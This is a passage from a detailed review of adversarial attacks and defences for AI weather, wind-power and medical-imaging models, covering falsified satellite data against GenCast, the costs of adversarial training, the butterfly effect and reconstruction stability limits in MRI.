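The idealised test in the table asks whether the data are noisier than usual. It gives the defender an advantage that no real defender has, because it assumes that the normal amount of noise is constant and exactly known. It still misses most attacks, because an estimate of the noise is itself uncertain. With n independent values, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of

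$$\sqrt{2/n}$$

A one-degree grid has 65,160 points, so the standard error of the noise variance, estimated for one variable at one time, is about 0.55%. An attack that raises the noise by 0.08% raises its variance by 0.16%, less than a third of the standard error.

Data from more variables or more days would make the test more sensitive, and an attacker who has to continue the attack for days gives the defender more data. But natural errors change with the season, the weather and the instruments, and nobody knows them to within a fraction of a percent.

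Checking each satellite separately looks more promising. Suppose a hundred satellites contribute equally and their errors are independent, so each accounts for 1% of the variance in the combined data. Tampering with one satellite can then raise the total variance by 0.16% only if it raises the variance of that satellite's own errors by 16%. With the same number of readings, that increase is almost 30 standard errors. The real advantage of separate checks would be smaller, because satellites differ in influence and forecasters can only judge a satellite's errors against other imperfect data. Imgrund and colleagues tested only the combined data, where the tampering is most diluted, so their conclusion that statistical detection is not viable is too broad.

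In the published version of the paper, Imgrund and colleagues name other signs of an attack to look for. The attack's changes don't have to obey the laws of physics, so a defender could check, for example, whether the winds and pressures are still consistent with each other. But real measurements aren't perfectly consistent either, and extreme weather is unusual by definition, so a strict check would raise false alarms about the events that matter most.

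The tests of FABLE show how false alarms can limit a defence. Deng and colleagues tried three standard programs for finding unusual data, none of which would be much use where attacks are rare. One of them, Isolation Forest, flagged 95% of the attacked inputs, but only 65% of its alarms were correct, which means about 51 false alarms for every 100 attacked inputs. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, the program flagged about half of the clean ones, and a centre that issues two forecasts a day would get about one false alarm a day. A second program caught 53% of the attacks, with about 30 false alarms per 100 attacked inputs. The third raised few false alarms but caught only 7% of the attacks.

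### Comparing forecasts and choosing sources

Forecasters could run a physics-based model to check the forecast whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. This keeps the speed of the AI model on ordinary days, but as Imgrund and colleagues point out, it fails when the attacker hides a storm, because a forecast of ordinary weather does not trigger the check. Forecasters could avoid this by running both models every time, but they would save no computation, although they could still benefit from the AI model's better accuracy.

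A disagreement between the two models would also be hard to interpret. AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier than physics-based ones, so a warning from the AI model alone may be correct. Suppose an attack causes one false warning in every 1,000, and the physics-based model fails to confirm that one and 20% of the others. About 200 of the 1,000 warnings would be unconfirmed, and only one of those would come from the attacker. Ignoring every unconfirmed warning would make the centre slightly more secure, but it would lose many good warnings.

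Cross-checking also assumes that the second model is less vulnerable to the attack. But both models may start from the same falsified data, and the GenCast experiments did not test whether changes designed for an AI model also distort a physics-based model's forecast. A check based on different measurements would be more independent.

Ensembles have the same weakness. GenCast's random starting noise makes the attack harder to design, but Imgrund and colleagues' attack shifted the median of five forecasts, so it evidently moved most of them in the same direction. Because the members of such an ensemble differ in their noise but share the falsified observations, forecasters can use the spread between them to judge how hard the weather is to predict, but not to detect false data.

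Could an ensemble provide a guarantee, as randomized smoothing does for images? The forecaster would add random noise to the starting data, run the model many times and take a vote on whether a storm is coming. The difficulty is the number of inputs. A noise increase of 0.08% corresponds to changes of about 4% of the usual error per value. One state of the atmosphere in this test has more than 5 million values, so the total length of the change is at least

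$$0.04 \times \sqrt{5{,}000{,}000} \approx 89$$

times the usual error. With 1,000 runs, randomized smoothing can guarantee a radius of about 2.5 times the added noise at most. The forecaster would have to add noise some 36 times larger than the usual error, which would wipe out the storm along with the attack.

The remaining option is to use only data from trusted sources. This reduces the number of possible attackers, but leaving out satellites also loses information, so it can make ordinary forecasts worse even if the model doesn't change. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites from US agencies, 14 from European ones and 3 from Chinese ones. If each centre trusted only satellites from its own country or region, an American centre would keep about half of the world's hundred or so, while a European centre would lose most of them. Both would still be vulnerable to sabotage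 or a break-in at a trusted source.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust the data. Their results justify testing such models against attacks before relying on them. The case for a delay is weaker, because nobody has yet run the attack through a real assimilation system and a delay would mean going without more accurate forecasts.

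### Adversarial training for wind power

Grid operators use forecasts of wind power to decide how much electricity other plants must supply. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial training on two kinds of model. One predicts the output of all onshore wind turbines in Germany from maps of forecast wind speed. The other predicts the output of a single wind farm from the farm's recent output and a short series of wind speeds at the site. The researchers trained a separate model of the second kind for each of ten farms in Australia.

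The attacker could change each wind speed by up to about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues chose this limit so that, for a common type of turbine, the change in wind could never alter the real output by more than 10% of its maximum. Any larger change in the forecast is therefore a model error. They attacked both models with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, after checking that doubling the number of steps did not strengthen the attack. The table gives the typical forecast error (root mean square) as a percentage of installed capacity.

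| | Germany, ordinary training | Germany, adversarial training | Wind farms, ordinary training | Wind farms, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.24% | 6.22% | 12.90% | 13.24% |
| Random noise | 5.22% | 6.21% | 13.01% | 13.29% |
| Gradient attack | 46.18% | 7.77% | 15.30% | 14.99% |

For Germany, adversarial training removed almost all of the damage from the attack but made ordinary forecasts about 19% less accurate. The country had 63.9 gigawatts of wind capacity in 2021. At that capacity, the defence adds about 0.6 gigawatts to the typical error on a normal day, while a successful attack on the undefended model produces an error of about 30 gigawatts.

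Adversarial training did very little for the wind farms. It lowered the error under attack by 0.31 points and raised the ordinary error by 0.34. If only the average error matters, it is worthwhile for a wind farm when more than half of forecasts are under attack, and for Germany once about one in 40 is. A grid operator might accept the higher ordinary error even if attacks were much rarer, since a single error of 30 gigawatts could do far more harm than many small ones.

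These losses in accuracy are averages over eight periods for Germany and ten farms in Australia, and the results varied more between periods or farms than between the two training methods. The ordinary and defended models were tested on the same data, which makes the comparison fairer, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the German model was so much more fragile because it has more inputs. It reads five hourly maps of 100 by 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds, for each hour it predicts, whereas an attacker of the wind farm model can alter only the few wind speeds at that site. The table shows that random noise had little effect, which fits this explanation, because many tiny changes have a large effect only when an attacker coordinates them. But the two models also differ in design, data and country, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

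If the number of inputs is the cause, forecasting a sample of wind farms separately and scaling the results up to the whole country may be an alternative to adversarial training. Heinrich and colleagues suggested this but did not test whether it would be as accurate as forecasting from maps.

They also tested attackers who wanted a specific forecast, such as steadily rising output, that they could profit from on an electricity market. When the German model had only ordinary training, attackers could make it forecast almost any pattern, even a zigzag. Adversarial training prevented this in most cases, though some individual attacks still succeeded.

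Their robustness score needs some care. One part of it compares the error under attack with the same model's ordinary error:

$$\text{score} = \exp\Big(1 - \frac{\text{error under attack}}{\text{ordinary error}}\Big)$$

with a maximum of 1. If an attack adds 2.4 points to an ordinary error of 12.9%, the score is 0.83. If it adds the same 2.4 points to an ordinary error of 5.24%, the score is 0.63. A less accurate model therefore looks more robust, and a defence that makes ordinary forecasts worse improves its own score. The errors in the table are a better guide.

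### Solar power, electricity demand and global weather

FEMUS-Nowcast, a 2025 study of short-term solar forecasts, reports that its defence did not reduce ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' tests with few training examples showed that this is possible. But training and testing a defence on weak attacks can produce the same result. Random noise hardly changed the German wind forecasts, so a defence trained and tested only on changes of that kind could show no loss of accuracy while giving almost no protection. The solar result is evidence of security without lost accuracy only to the extent that the defended model also withstands a multi-step attack designed against it.

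Forecasts of electricity demand are open to similar attacks. Heinrich and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers pushed such forecasts in a direction that would benefit an attacker. That work does not show what drawbacks adversarial training would have.

The effect of adversarial training on global weather models is unknown. Imgrund and colleagues did not try it because they expect it to require too much computation or make the forecasts worse. The computing demand is plausible, because adversarial training is already slow for image classifiers, and each attack step against GenCast has to pass through several rounds of noise removal. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict from the wind-power results, because a global weather model has to stay sensitive to small real differences in the atmosphere.

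However, a weather model might not need to resist every attack if it were robust enough to force attackers to add more noise, which ordinary statistical checks could then detect. The two older attacks on GenCast needed so much noise to produce extreme wind or rain that the idealised test would have caught at least 95% of attempts.

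## How sensitive a weather model should be

Small differences in the atmosphere can lead to very different weather, so a model that ignores small differences in its starting data will sometimes be wrong. The white paper *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) uses this as an argument against most adversarial training of weather models. The technology company Eviden produced it for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as part of Destination Earth, an EU initiative to build a digital replica of the planet.

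They expect adversarial training to smooth the model's response, which would make its forecasts worse and affect its confidence in them. They call this a "trade-off between reliability and security". They compare it with the case of a T-shirt whose print stops a self-driving car from recognising the wearer as a person. Developers can add pictures of people in such shirts to the training data with the label "person", because the wearer is still a person. But a slightly different atmosphere may really produce a storm, so the original forecast may be the wrong label for the altered data. A companion white paper, *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting* (Schmidt, Akila and colleagues, 2026), also treats robustness as desirable only while the model can still capture unstable weather.

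Mahendran and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training only against specific weaknesses, where a small change in the data drastically alters the forecast when it shouldn't. They add that training on altered data close to the point where a forecast switches from "no storm" to "storm" could make a model more robust. But this could worsen its other forecasts and would need a lot of computation.

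The white paper reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have published an adversarially trained global weather model, so the claim is untested. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) describes the closest method, which trains models of chaotic systems to amplify errors less. It is meant to keep long forecasts stable, not to resist attacks. Heinrich and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy in their wind-power trial, but chaos does not explain it, because the allowed changes in wind speed could alter the real power output only a little.

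Falsified data differ from a real change in the weather because an attacker changes the data but not the atmosphere. The right forecast is therefore still the one for the original data. But if the altered data could also describe a real atmosphere, the model's input would be the same in both cases. A model that ignores the alteration will then be right under attack and wrong when the difference is real. The classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' proof had the same problem. How much accuracy a weather model would lose depends on how often real weather resembles the altered data.

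### The butterfly effect

Suppose the difference between two forecasts doubled every day, whatever its size. Halving the error in the starting data would then make forecasts useful for one more day, and cutting it to a thousandth would add about ten days. With good enough data, forecasters could predict the weather as far ahead as they liked.

Better starting data cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely because of the butterfly effect. Very small differences grow faster than large ones, so each further improvement in the data extends the forecast by less time. Selz and Craig (2026) describe this growth in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* A tiny difference between the starting data of two forecasts first changes individual clouds and thunderstorms, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two forecasts no longer resemble each other. Waves in the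 air and the outflow from storms then spread the difference, and after about two weeks it has changed even the largest weather patterns.

To measure this growth, researchers start an ensemble from almost identical data and track how far the winds drift apart. The usual measure is the difference kinetic energy:

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \operatorname{var}(u) + \operatorname{var}(v)$$

Here u is the eastward wind, v is the northward wind, and the variances are across the forecasts in the ensemble. If five forecasts give eastward winds of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 m/s at one place and all give the same northward wind, the DKE there is 2. If the eastward winds later spread to 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 m/s, the DKE rises to 8.

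Selz and Craig ran five forecasts with each model from data for 26 June 2021, with starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, DKE grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. None of the six AI models consistently reproduced the butterfly effect. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no rapid growth, as Selz and Craig had already found for Pangu-Weather in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023). GraphCast came closest to the physics-based model's growth rate, but the differences between its forecasts were mostly numerical noise and did not start in areas of rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, a Google model that is partly physics-based, the rapid growth disappeared when they ran the models on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor.

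These tests used tiny changes to the starting data. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) instead studied four AI models that create their own ensembles, including GenCast and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. It compared 50 forecasts from each model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using the same start date as Selz and Craig. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread among forecasts grew realistically, and the largest differences moved to larger scales over time, as they should.

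Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales, but most of the evidence comes from NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 km, its DKE started at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's and did not catch up. In the other three models, the spread at that scale started near its natural limit, so it could not grow rapidly. The study therefore provides little evidence of how those three would respond to a tiny change.

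### Why less sensitive models can forecast better

The missing butterfly effect may be one reason AI forecasts are so accurate. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace both the missing effect and the accuracy to the training data. AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, an archive of past weather with a grid spacing of about 31 km, using states 6 to 24 hours apart. These data omit most of the small, fast processes that make tiny errors grow. A model can still learn the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather without learning to amplify errors through them.

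Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that behaves like a very simple atmosphere. Eight slow variables represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. The researchers trained networks of the same design on data of varying completeness. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Errors in those variables grew about an eighth as fast in the network as in the true system. A network trained on every variable at every time step did show the effect, with small errors growing rapidly, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

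Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Huawei published four versions of it, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one repeatedly on its own output. They counted a forecast as skilful as long as its predicted departures from normal air pressure patterns, about 5.5 km above the ground, correlated at 0.6 or more with the real ones. With 24-hour steps, small differences grew slowly and the forecast stayed skilful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, they grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model, but the forecast stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

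The shorter steps may also have reduced skill because every step adds some error, and a nine-day forecast takes 216 steps with the one-hour version but only 9 with the 24-hour version. Huawei intended the shorter versions only to fill the gaps between longer steps. The one-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than is physically realistic, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 results are better evidence on the cause of the rapid growth. In those experiments, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps, so short steps alone do not cause rapid growth.

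Networks trained on incomplete data can also predict the past, which should be almost impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere, so small errors grow rapidly when researchers run the physical equations backwards. But a network trained on ERA5 in reverse order made skilful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. In Lorenz 96, backward predictions failed as expected once the network had complete data. This supports the explanation that networks trained on incomplete data learn a smoother system than the real one.

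Selz and Craig emphasise errors in the training data instead. The changes in their test were a thousandth of the usual error in estimates of the atmosphere. A model trained to minimise its average error should give nearly the same forecast for two states that close together, because the data cannot show which is closer to the truth. The Lorenz 96 experiments suggest that the effect can be missing without such errors, since it was also missing when the data were exact but incomplete. On either explanation, a model can become more accurate by ignoring details that it cannot learn to use from its training data.

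The white paper's argument is limited because a model can be insensitive to random changes far smaller than the usual errors in the data without making worse forecasts. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms everyday forecasts, because the larger errors already in the starting data matter more. They name widespread thunderstorms over continents and tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms as possible exceptions.

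### Average and worst-case sensitivity

AI weather models respond very little to tiny random changes, but an attacker can mislead them with small ones by choosing the direction of the change. The same is true in image recognition.

Suppose the starting data consist of only two numbers. Each day, the model multiplies any change in the first number by 1.2 and any change in the second by 0.2. On average, half the squared length of a random change is in each number, so after one day its typical size is

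$$\sqrt{\frac{1.2^2 + 0.2^2}{2}} \approx 0.86$$

times what it was. The random change has shrunk. If an attacker puts the whole change into the first number, it grows by 20% on the first day and is about six times its original size after ten days. The Lipschitz constant for one day is 1.2, the worst case, but a test with random noise measures the average of 0.86.

The gap between random and worst-case changes is wider when there are more directions. Suppose that each day, changes grow 1.8-fold in one direction out of 100 and shrink to a tenth of their size in all the others. A random change shrinks to about a fifth of its original size on the first day. The part in the growing direction then dominates, and after four days the change is back to about its original size. A change entirely in the growing direction grows to 10.5 times its original size over the same four days.

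Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, found that random changes to the starting data of the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather shrank sharply in the first step and took about four days to regain their original size. To find changes that grow immediately, they added a random pattern to the starting data, ran the forecast, and used the difference from the unaltered forecast to construct the next pattern. After 96 such runs, they combined the patterns into changes that grew from the first day. They repeated this daily for three months.

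This search needs no gradients, so an attacker who can run the model but cannot see its parameters could use it to find sensitive directions. Producing a particular false storm would take more work.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, altered FourCastNet's inputs by about 5%, once at random and once with the fast gradient sign method. The random changes did not noticeably distort the wind forecast, but the changes chosen by that method produced false wind patterns and a larger error. Ordinary errors rarely form patterns like the one used in the GenCast attack, so a model can learn to ignore them and still be vulnerable to attack.

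Some AI models are also sensitive to random noise. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that Aurora removed much of the noise added to its starting data and then produced realistic weather. The same test severely disrupted forecasts from GraphCast and from AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model. Noise tests can therefore reveal an unreliable model, but a model that passes them is not necessarily secure.

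A strong response to a chosen change can be correct. The patterns that Winkler and Denhard found were concentrated in places such as the jet streams, where the real atmosphere is often unstable. ECMWF deliberately adds fast-growing patterns of this kind to its physics-based ensemble to cover more of the possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues contrast FourCastNet with classical methods, in which they expect small changes to have acceptable effects. But they did not run a physics-based model on the altered data, so their test cannot show how much of FourCastNet's response was wrong.

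Other evidence suggests that part of the sensitivity is real and part is specific to each model. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) describes changes to the starting data that greatly improved GraphCast's ten-day forecasts. The same changes also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, but by less. Some of the changes probably corrected real errors in the starting data, while others only compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

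### What more smoothing could do to forecasts

A smoother model could have better average scores and still miss the most dangerous weather. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 m/s in one of two towns, and the data do not show which. A model that picks one town is exactly right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 20 m/s in both towns, once for the false storm and once for the missed one, which Winkler and Denhard call a double penalty. Its squared errors total 400 on average. A model that predicts an extra 10 m/s in both towns always has a total of 200. It scores better, but if warnings start at an extra 15 m/s, neither town ever gets a warning.

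Now suppose that a small difference in the data does show which town the storm will hit. A sufficiently sensitive model can be exactly right, while a model too smooth to use the difference still predicts 10 m/s for both towns, which adds 200 to that day's squared error. If this happens on one day in 100, and smoothing removes 3 from the squared error on each of the other 99 days by reducing the response to noise, the average squared error still falls by almost 1.

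Nobody has measured this effect in an adversarially trained weather model, and in the wind-power trial the average error got worse. There is more evidence that good average scores can hide failures on extremes. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, including one whose training data had no tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. That version was about as accurate as the others for global weather but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, because of the missing examples rather than smoothing. Chen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an evaluation of AI models that make a single forecast. These models located weather systems accurately, but their forecasts were too smooth and underestimated extreme wind and rain.

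Smoothing could also affect confidence, as the white paper warns. It would probably make weather ensembles over-confident, whereas most adversarially trained image networks are under-confident. According to Schmidt and colleagues, an ensemble's spread should be about equal to its average error. Suppose both are 3 °C. If smoothing halves the model's response to differences in the starting data, the spread falls to 1.5 °C. The error may stay close to 3 °C because it also comes from other faults in the model, which would leave the ensemble over-confident.

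Existing ensembles show this problem. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study that used three methods to vary Pangu-Weather's starting data, and all three understated the uncertainty. GenCast might be less affected by smoothing because it also creates spread with random noise inside the model.

To follow Mahendran and colleagues' advice, developers would have to distinguish a model's weaknesses from its correct responses to unstable weather. When an attack makes the AI model predict a storm, they could run the same data through a physics-based model. If that model also predicts a storm, the AI model's response is probably realistic, and training it away could make ordinary forecasts worse. If the physics-based model predicts calm weather, developers could use its forecast as the correct answer in adversarial training. This would take a lot of computing, because they would need new attacks and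 new physics-based forecasts as the AI model changed. It also wouldn't stop attacks that exploit real instability in the atmosphere, which forecasters can prevent only by detecting false data or keeping it out.

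## Medicine: diagnosis from images and reconstruction of scans

A faint shadow on a chest X-ray may be the only sign of a tumour, so a model that ignores small differences could be harder to fool but more likely to miss disease. Researchers have studied this trade-off in diagnosis, where a model assigns an image to a category such as "pneumonia", and in reconstruction, where it turns a scanner's raw measurements into an image for a doctor to read. For reconstruction, a short proof shows that there is a limit to how accurate and stable any method can be.

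### Adversarial training on X-rays and scans

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) used 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 images from knee MRI scans and 6,691 from lung CT scans. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a sixth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made diagnosis from unaltered images clearly worse on the two small datasets. The loss was smaller on the X-rays, which fits Raghunathan and colleagues' view that part of the trade-off comes from too little data.

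To reduce the loss further, Han and colleagues changed the networks' batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the internal signals to a standard average and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. Attacked images produce different signals from clean ones, so a single set of layers is a compromise between the two. Han and colleagues gave each network one set for clean images and another for attacked images, and used the same other parameters for both. They found no significant difference in ordinary diagnosis between these networks and undefended ones.

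That result does not rule out a modest loss in performance, because the main X-ray test used only 202 images and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. The defended network was less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which appears in 2.4% of the collection. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, it was slightly worse than the ordinary network at recognising enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

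A bigger problem is that the accuracy comes from one set of layers and the robustness from another, and a hospital does not know which to use because it does not know whether an image has been attacked. Using the first set for every image gives up much of the protection, while using the second gives up the accuracy. The hospital could try to detect attacks first, but Tramèr's theorem suggests that this is nearly as hard as classifying attacked images correctly.

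Adversarial training also improved maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. Six radiologists rated these maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with two sets of layers. Better maps may help doctors notice when a network is relying on the wrong part of an image, but Han and colleagues did not test whether they improve diagnosis.

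### Cancer slides and vision transformers

*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of network at identifying subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer from microscope slides. One was ResNet, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. The other was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. The networks trained on slides from 897 patients with kidney cancer and 191 with stomach cancer, and each test used slides from 249 patients at a different hospital.

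The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For two classes, this is the probability that a random case of one class gets a higher score for that class than a random case of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5. The three attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015.

| | No attack | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
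| Kidney, ResNet, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, transformer, ordinary training | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Kidney, transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet, ordinary training | 0.782 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Stomach, ResNet, adversarial training | 0.754 | 0.731 | 0.679 | 0.595 |
| Stomach, transformer, adversarial training | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.657 |

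Adversarial training lowered the ordinary AUROC by 0.006 to 0.031. The smallest loss is within the variation between repeated training runs. Two sets of normalisation layers gave no extra protection here. The kidney network with them reached an AUROC of 0.946 without an attack, slightly below the 0.954 of plain adversarial training.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers because they resist attacks much better after ordinary training. But on kidney slides, the adversarially trained ResNet did better than either transformer under every attack and lost almost no accuracy on unattacked images. On stomach slides, the adversarially trained transformer did better than the equivalent ResNet only under the medium and strong attacks. A hospital willing to use adversarial training therefore has less reason to switch to transformers than the paper suggests.

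The attacks were also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the strong attack changes each by less than half a brightness step in an ordinary image file. Saving the file would round such a change away, so the attacker would need access to the software that feeds images to the model. With a larger budget of 0.1, the standard multi-step attack changed the ordinary transformer's answer on 61% of image tiles and ResNet's on 64%, so the transformer's advantage almost disappeared. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider attacks of this size less relevant because people might see them, but the one doctor in their visibility test began to notice the noise only at about 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for ResNet.

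*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tested small medical images with AutoAttack at a budget between these extremes, 4/255, which is about ten times that of the strong attack on the slides. Networks that relied on non-robust features fell to 0% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class). Adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%. The attack still lowered their balanced accuracy by 18.6 points on one collection (from 76.1% to 57.5%) but only 5.8 on another (from 73.7% to 67.9%), so the protection depends heavily on the type of image.

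### Medical foundation models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that developers adapt to particular tasks. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) adapts such a model to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 95.43% of questions about unaltered images correctly. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered this to 92.77%, a loss of 2.7 points that amounts to 58% more mistakes. A second version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost almost the same amount, falling from 94.25% to 91.47%. Both adversarially fine-tuned versions were still much more accurate than the best general model without fine-tuning, which scored 78.00%.

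Most pathology foundation models use vision transformers. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* points out that attackers can exploit the mechanism that lets a transformer relate distant parts of an image, and that an attack might cause the model to classify a malignant tumour as benign.

Adapting a foundation model with little computation can also make it less reliable when nobody is attacking it. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical models on 40 kinds of image damage, 28 of them specific to medicine. One adaptation method, LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. In models that outline organs or tumours, LoRA led to nearly twice as much degradation as retraining the whole model. None of the damage was designed to fool a model, so these tests measure reliability, not security.

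### Who would attack a diagnosis?

Han and colleagues describe two possible attackers. If insurers use a model to approve claims, a fraudster might alter a scan to claim for an illness the patient does not have or a treatment the patient does not need. If regulators judge a cancer drug by how much tumours shrink on scans, its maker might alter the follow-up images. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the attackers would have a financial motive and might have access to the images.

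Whether to defend a model against attacks depends on how much harm its mistakes cause. Suppose 100 of the patients a hospital screens have a tumour, and adversarial training reduces the share of these tumours that the model finds from 90% to 88%. The model then misses two more tumours. Few people would think that worthwhile to stop four fraudulent claims, but if the defence stopped attackers from hiding four tumours, it would save more patients than it harmed.

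The hospital and the insurer don't have to use the same model, however. The insurer could defend the model that approves payments, while the hospital keeps the more accurate one for diagnosis. Scanners could also sign each image cryptographically, so that software could detect any later change. This would stop both of Han and colleagues' attackers from altering a finished scan, and it would not make diagnosis less accurate. It would not stop someone who tampered with the scanner itself.

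A doctor who checks the model's answer also gives some protection, but only if the answer is visible in the image. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues note that a pathologist can check a cancer's subtype on the slide but not a prediction of how the patient will respond to treatment. Doctors might not discover an error in that prediction until months later.

### How an MRI scanner makes an image

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies rather than pixels. These measurements describe how strongly the image's brightness varies in waves of different widths and directions. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. A computer can calculate the image from the full set of frequencies using a standard formula, the inverse Fourier transform.

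Measuring every frequency takes a long time, so scanners often skip most of them. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, but a scan that measures a quarter of the frequencies supplies only 16,384 numbers, so many different images fit the same measurements. For example, if a scanner measured only the sum of two pixels and got 8, the pixels could be 3 and 5, or 4 and 4. The change from one pair to the other is in the null space, the set of changes that do not affect the measurements.

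The computer has to choose among these images using assumptions about what a scan looks like. Total-variation minimisation, a classical method, picks the image with the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels among those that fit the measurements. This favours smooth areas with sharp edges. A neural network instead learns from past scans what knees or brains usually look like. Some networks clean up a rough first image, while others alternate between cleaning the image and correcting it to fit the measurements.

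### Why no method can be both accurate and stable on faint details

Suppose a method Ψ turns measurements y into an image Ψ(y). Let x be a healthy scan with measurements y, and x' the same scan with a small lesion and measurements y'. If the method recovers both images to within an error of e, then going from x to x' by way of the two reconstructions gives

$$\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|x-\Psi(y)\| + \|\Psi(y)-\Psi(y')\| + \|\Psi(y')-x'\| \;\le\; 2e + L\,\|y-y'\|$$

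where L is the method's Lipschitz constant. Rearranging gives the bound:

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\|x-x'\| - 2e}{\|y-y'\|}$$

If two images differ by 1, their measurements differ by 0.01 and each image is reconstructed to within 0.1, the reconstructions differ by at least 0.8, so L is at least 0.8/0.01 = 80. An error of only 0.01 in a healthy patient's measurements can then change the reconstruction by 0.8 and make a lesion appear. The opposite error can make a real lesion disappear.

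A smoother method avoids this but cannot show the lesion accurately. If L is 1, the same inequality requires e to be at least (1 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.5. The best such a method can do is show the lesion at about half strength in both patients. The bound applies to any method, whether or not it uses a neural network. Checking the result against the measurements does not help, because both images fit them almost equally well. Better measurements would reduce the L needed for an accurate image. If the scanner also measured the frequencies that the lesion affects, so that the two patients' measurements differed by 0.5, L would only have to be at least 1.6 for an e of 0.1.

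Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, proved a more general result and demonstrated it with an artificial tumour. The tumour changed the image by 0.4 but the measurements by only 0.0056. They trained a network to recover the scan with and without the tumour. Tiny changes to the measurements then made the network show a tumour in the healthy scan and remove it from the other. A classical method was not fooled in this way, but it did not show the tumour in either case.

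They also proved that random noise can cause such errors with a probability above zero, though that probability may be very small. With 16,384 measurements, a random change typically has only about 1/128 of its length (one over the square root of 16,384) in the direction that turns healthy measurements into diseased ones. Random noise therefore has to be about 128 times as large as a deliberate change to have a similar effect. How often a scanner's own noise creates or hides a lesion depends on how strong the noise is and how faintly the lesion registers.

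### Unstable networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT scans. They searched for tiny changes that would distort the reconstruction most, added small details to see whether the network kept them, and gave the networks more measurements than they had trained with.

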